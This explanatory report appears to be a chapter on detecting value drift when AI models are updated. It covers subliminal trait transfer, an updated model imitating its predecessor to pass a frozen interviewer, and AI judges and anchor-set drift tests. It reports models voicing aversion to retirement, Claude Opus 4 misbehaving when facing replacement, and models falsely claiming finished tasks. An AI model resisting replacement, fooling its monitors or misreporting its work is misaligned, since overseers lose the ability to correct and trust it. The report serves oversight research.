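Models with a common origin can also pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts their experiment, in which a teacher model obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned only on those numbers became obsessed with cats too. The numbers contained no mention of cats that a reader could have removed. The effect depends on the student starting from the same model as the teacher, or a very similar one.

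A short calculation shows why the common start matters. Let *d* be the small difference in weights between the teacher and the original from which both models started. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that starts as the original and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the size of the step. The part of that change that points along *d* is proportional to

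*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. So, whatever the text is about, the step never takes the student away from the teacher along *d*, and nearly always takes it closer. If the student starts from unrelated weights, nothing guarantees this.

The calculation doesn't show that the pull is strong enough to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* calls the effect fragile, having found it only when the student trained through LoRA, a common kind of adapter, and not when training adjusted all the weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and could vanish when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits leave overlapping signals. Students picked up a group of similar traits early in training, and more specific effects emerged later. A student could therefore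 acquire a trait that is similar to its teacher's but not the same.

None of this can have a lasting effect on an interviewer whose weights never change. Something in a December transcript might sway its verdict in one interview, but the influence ends with the conversation.

Retraining the original would remove that protection. The updated model grew out of the original, so they have the common origin that subliminal learning needs, and training the original on any text the updated model wrote could pass on its traits. Such training would happen if the original were taught a missing concept by predicting the updated model's episodes, as proposed, or if an out-of-date interviewer were refreshed on recent customer conversations. Checking the text for bad behaviour first wouldn't be enough, because the trait need not appear in it. It is safer to put new facts in the interviewer's instructions.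 If the retailer must retrain the interviewer, it can use text from people or unrelated models and keep the untouched checkpoint.

### Passing as the original

No interview could expose an updated model that imitated the original perfectly, but small, informal tests suggest that newer models can't yet imitate older ones reliably. When told to answer exam questions as an older model would, the newer models could perform at roughly its level. But they seldom made the same mistakes, and their answers hardly changed when they were told to imitate a different older model. An older model was also harder to imitate when it could reason at length before answering, so letting its interviewer do this is a simple precaution for the retailer.

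Those tests may understate the risk here. The newer models in them were separate products, whereas the retailer's updated model keeps most of the original's weights and habits. To pass an interview, the updated model only needs to predict which replies the original would approve of, which may be much easier than copying the original's answers. In the experiments on former capitals, twelve verdicts were enough to teach a model which kind of answer its judge rejected. This is another reason to keep the interviewer's verdicts out of the data for the next update.

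## Records from deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers changed the models on purpose and knew what to look for. With a deployed model, nobody knows in advance which values have changed, if any have, so a check depends on what someone saved before the update. Developers have begun to keep old weights and answers, though mostly for reasons other than measuring drift.

### Which old models remain

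In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its four reasons is that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The others are that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, that some users value particular models, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

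A company can keep a model's weights and still retire the model from service. Anthropic says that the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves, so it retires old ones, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates, shows eight retirements between the promise and the start of December 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired twelve months after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, so a retailer that rents a Claude model has about two months to finish logging the model's answers. After that, it can't use the model as an interviewer. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies as a drawback of retiring them.

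Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An outsider could still use it to question a later Claude. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, though it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

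TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists retirement dates for three companies' models. OpenAI planned to withdraw the original GPT-5 models and o3 from its developer service on 11 December 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions in January 2027. These are the dates when customers lose access, and they don't show whether OpenAI keeps the weights. Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. A program that put the same questions to "Gemini 2.5 Pro" every month would record a sudden change in December because a different model was answering under the old name.

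According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, an August 2026 article on model retirements, a full Claude model name always refers to one frozen checkpoint, while OpenAI can change the checkpoint behind its Sol, Terra and Luna names, so the retailer should log the exact version wherever the developer discloses it.

The settings used to record a model's answers may also be unavailable later. The version of Anthropic's developer interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Earlier versions already refused any value except the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. If the retailer had logged its old model's answers at temperature zero, it could not question a newer Claude at the same setting, so logging at the default is safer.

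A developer that keeps the weights also has to keep old software running, as the hardware and the code around it change, to be able to use those weights. Anima Labs, a research group that campaigns for access to retired models, says that it and another group, Upward Spiral, have offered to help set up a foundation that would look after retired models while protecting trade secrets. Such a foundation could also run old models as interviewers for people outside the company.

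*Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, describes Olle Häggström's worry about keeping every model. If a released model turned out to be dangerously good at designing biological weapons, someone might steal the saved weights, or the model might copy itself out. But a developer that deleted such a model would lose the original it needed to check any version trained from it.

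### Retirement interviews

Anthropic's second promise was to interview each model when retiring it. In one or more sessions, Anthropic asks the model about its development, use and deployment, and especially any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts with its own analysis. It did not promise to publish them or to act on the preferences.

Anthropic first tried the process on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral, but they included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's account quotes a few sentences from those interviews, including a hope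 that lessons from Opus 3 would help make later systems "more capable, ethical, and beneficial to humanity". Opus 3's answers also expressed interest in sharing its own writing, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

These interviews would be a poor measure of drift, and Anthropic didn't design them for that purpose. They focus on the model's own history and wishes, so they reveal little about how it would treat a customer. Anthropic describes the retirement report as a bookend to its pre-release tests, but the weights behind a full Claude model name don't change between the two. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the questions, the context or chance.

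That difference would still be worth knowing, because it would show how much an unchanged model's answers can vary. Anthropic could compare versions by asking the outgoing model and its replacement the same standard set of questions during the weeks when both are in service. It could also make the comparison later, since it has the weights.

The main criticism is that the context of the interview can bias the answers. Anthropic accepts that the setting, whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and how much it trusts the company can all have this effect. Before Opus 3 expressed the quoted hope, Anthropic had also told it about its deployment and how users responded to it, and praise may well lead to a warmer answer. People who often talked to Sonnet 3.6 about such topics thought its neutral answers were unusual for it.

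In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz worries that enthusiasts who draw out unusual sides of a model may mistake what they find for its true self, and that Anthropic may make the same mistake with a model that can plainly tell it is in a welfare assessment. (Model welfare is the question of whether an AI system has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern.) He reports in *Fable and Mythos* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted.

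A bias that affects both models equally cancels out when they are compared, but this one may differ between them, because the newer model may be better at recognising the interview. The retailer could ask some of its questions in ordinary customer conversations, where neither model has much reason to suspect a test.

### Asking successive versions the same thing

Anima Labs' archive, *Still Alive*, goes further than Anthropic's published interviews. It holds 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of their own retirement. It reports that all current Claude models express a preference for continuing and an aversion to ending, even when the interviewers had very different dispositions. This consistency across interviewers partly answers the objection about context, though every interview was about retirement.

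Starlight (2026) says that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones. The claim comes from *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written for Anima Labs that the group did not review. Starlight suspects that the models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, in ways that harm them. The same data could also mean that training made newer models mind retirement less, or that it taught them to talk about it more calmly.

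*Opus 4.7 Part 3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some reason to suspect the last of these. Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them. He adds that nobody knows exactly what happened and that Anthropic was investigating. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he reports seeing clear attempts to fix some of these problems in the next version.

Testing how the models behave would help separate the explanations. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. Someone with access to all 14 models could run those scenarios on each and see whether the less averse models also misbehave less. If the models' interview answers became calmer from version to version while their behavior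 stayed the same, the change would probably be in how they talk.

Developers may train a new version from a new base, with different data, and keep the family name, so the 14 models can't be treated as 14 stages of one model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 calls them two configurations of "a new large language model", so these two names share one set of weights. A difference in answers between separately trained models is not drift, because neither is an earlier state of the other, but it can still matter to a customer who has to switch between them.

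The choice of questions also limits any survey of this kind. An archive of answers about retirement can't show whether a model became more willing to mislead customers. Anima Labs argues in its guidance on welfare evaluations that nobody can predict which aspect of a model's behaviour will be most informative.

### Comparisons in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards compare each new Claude with earlier ones on what the models say about themselves and how they behave.

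The card for Mythos Preview reports about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's circumstances. *Section 5*, a summary of the card's welfare chapter, also gives results from simulated conversations. On a scale of expressed inauthenticity, where lower is better, Mythos Preview scored about 1.33, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.46 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 1.60. Mythos Preview also had the highest score for apparent wellbeing, though it told the welfare team not to trust its assessments.

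The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 contains a more useful comparison. Anthropic found that the model's self-rated sentiment was among the highest and most consistent of any model it had evaluated. Yet its apparent mood during training, deployment and test conversations was neutral to mildly positive, much like that of earlier models. Either recalibration or training that affected only the answers could produce this pattern. The two measures may also concern different things, as a person can be content with a job and show no particular mood while doing it. The concern Opus 5 expressed most often was that its self-reports might be unreliable. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* puts the share of such disclaimers at 97%. A disclaimer this common can't help anyone distinguish reliable reports from unreliable ones.

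Anthropic tests behaviour with an automated audit in which one AI model simulates users and situations and another scores what the tested model does. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall than Opus 5, which was released between the two Mythos models, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as an improvement therefore depends on which model it is compared with.

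The overall score also combined changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A retailer whose staff rely on the model to check who is allowed a refund would care more about its readiness to accept unverifiable claims than about its overall score.

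Comparisons with recent models can miss a slow decline, for the same reason the retailer's weekly checks could. Anthropic has kept its old weights, so it could run one fixed old model through the audit for every new card. Readers could then compare each release with the same model.

### Which model does the scoring

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe the audit in detail in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a method Anthropic had introduced in its Claude 4 system card. A version of Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals simulated the users. Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns for each kind of behaviour. It couldn't see which model it was scoring unless the model identified itself.

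Opus 4 was therefore judging its own conversations along with those of other models. Hiding the names doesn't remove a judge's preference for familiar text. A strong bias seems unlikely here, because Bowman and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. A blind spot would be harder to notice, since Opus 4 would have it both as a tested model and as the judge.

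Bowman and colleagues also warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on which behaviours a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts probed. Clear differences between models scored in the same exercise generally reflect real differences in behaviour. A reader can therefore compare two models within one system card, but shouldn't subtract a score in one card from a score in another. If the developer changed the judge between the two cards, that change would account for part of the difference.

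Unlike with the frozen interviewer, the developer in this arrangement may use its newest model as the judge, because that is usually the most capable one. If that model's standards have shifted, it will apply the new standards to its predecessors too, and they may look worse or better than they did at release. Anthropic also publishes Claude's review of the alignment assessment in a system card as a further check, but that review can share Claude's faults.

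### Testing whether the judge has moved

When an AI judge's scores for a company's product fall, either the product's replies got worse or the judge changed, perhaps because its developer updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell which. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored, and then has the current judge score them at regular intervals. The items and the human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

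With an ordinary significance test, false alarms add up over repeated checks as they do over many topics. Li uses a method that allows the company to look as often as it likes. For each re-scored item, let

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2,

where *y* is the judge's score and *h* the human score, both between 0 and 1. Let *g*₀ be the average of *g* over the whole anchor set at the start. The company begins with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each item, it multiplies its money by

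1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier items only. A second bet, with the sign reversed, pays off if the judge has become more lenient. While the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages 1, so the money isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone looks. With five separate ratings and two directions there are ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

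Suppose the judge and the people agree on average, so *g*₀ is 0.5, and an updated judge scores every item 0.15 lower. Then *g* falls to 0.425. With λ at 1 and no noise, the money grows by 7.5% per anchor and passes 100 after 64 anchors. If the company re-scores one anchor for every five new replies, it will have seen 320 replies by then.

A similar process monitors the product's own scores for a fall. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of replies after the product alarm (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the product alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes after the guard window, the verdict is that the product got worse. A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the company has to allow enough time and anchor data for the anchor alarm to go off before the window ends.

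Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after item 300. In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most ratings. In the other, Li kept the same judge but gave it stricter instructions, which caused a larger drop in most scores. This second test had 120 runs per dataset, and in half of them the product got worse at the same time. Under Li's rule, "judge" is the right verdict in those runs too, because nobody can trust the product's scores until the judge is fixed. The table shows how many runs ended with that verdict.

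| Change to the judge | Set-up | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| More lenient model | 200 anchors, one every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 200 anchors, guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions | 200 anchors, guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

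The paper's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its results table shows 120 runs. When nothing changed, the 200-anchor set-up wrongly attributed a change to the judge in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. A standard rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 runs and 67% of unchanged TL;DR runs.

The first row shows how much a small anchor set can miss. A small set can also lead the system to identify the wrong cause. In a further test with an artificially harsher judge, the system re-scored 50 anchors every 20 items and attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs, although only the judge had changed. The system never made this error with the lenient judge, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

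The retailer's frozen interviewer has fixed weights, but its server, software and instructions may change, for example when the retailer adds a list of new discounts to the instructions. The retailer could have people label 200 old customer transcripts, then have the interviewer score them before each round of interviews. If its verdicts had changed by more than chance would explain, the retailer would fix the set-up before drawing conclusions about December's model. The updated model could score the same transcripts to show whether its standard for "misleading" had shifted.

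The alarm responds only to a change in the gap, but the human labels can expose a fault the judge had from the start. Suppose people mark 40 of the 200 transcripts as misleading and the original model flags only 25 of those. If most of the other 15 are replies that say "terms apply" without naming the cancellation fee, the retailer has found a kind of misleading reply that the original model tends to miss.

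Human labels go out of date too. If customers come to expect shops to state every fee up front, the old labels will be too lenient, and a judge that matches the new expectations will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The method also pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a judge whose verdicts have changed only on refunds.
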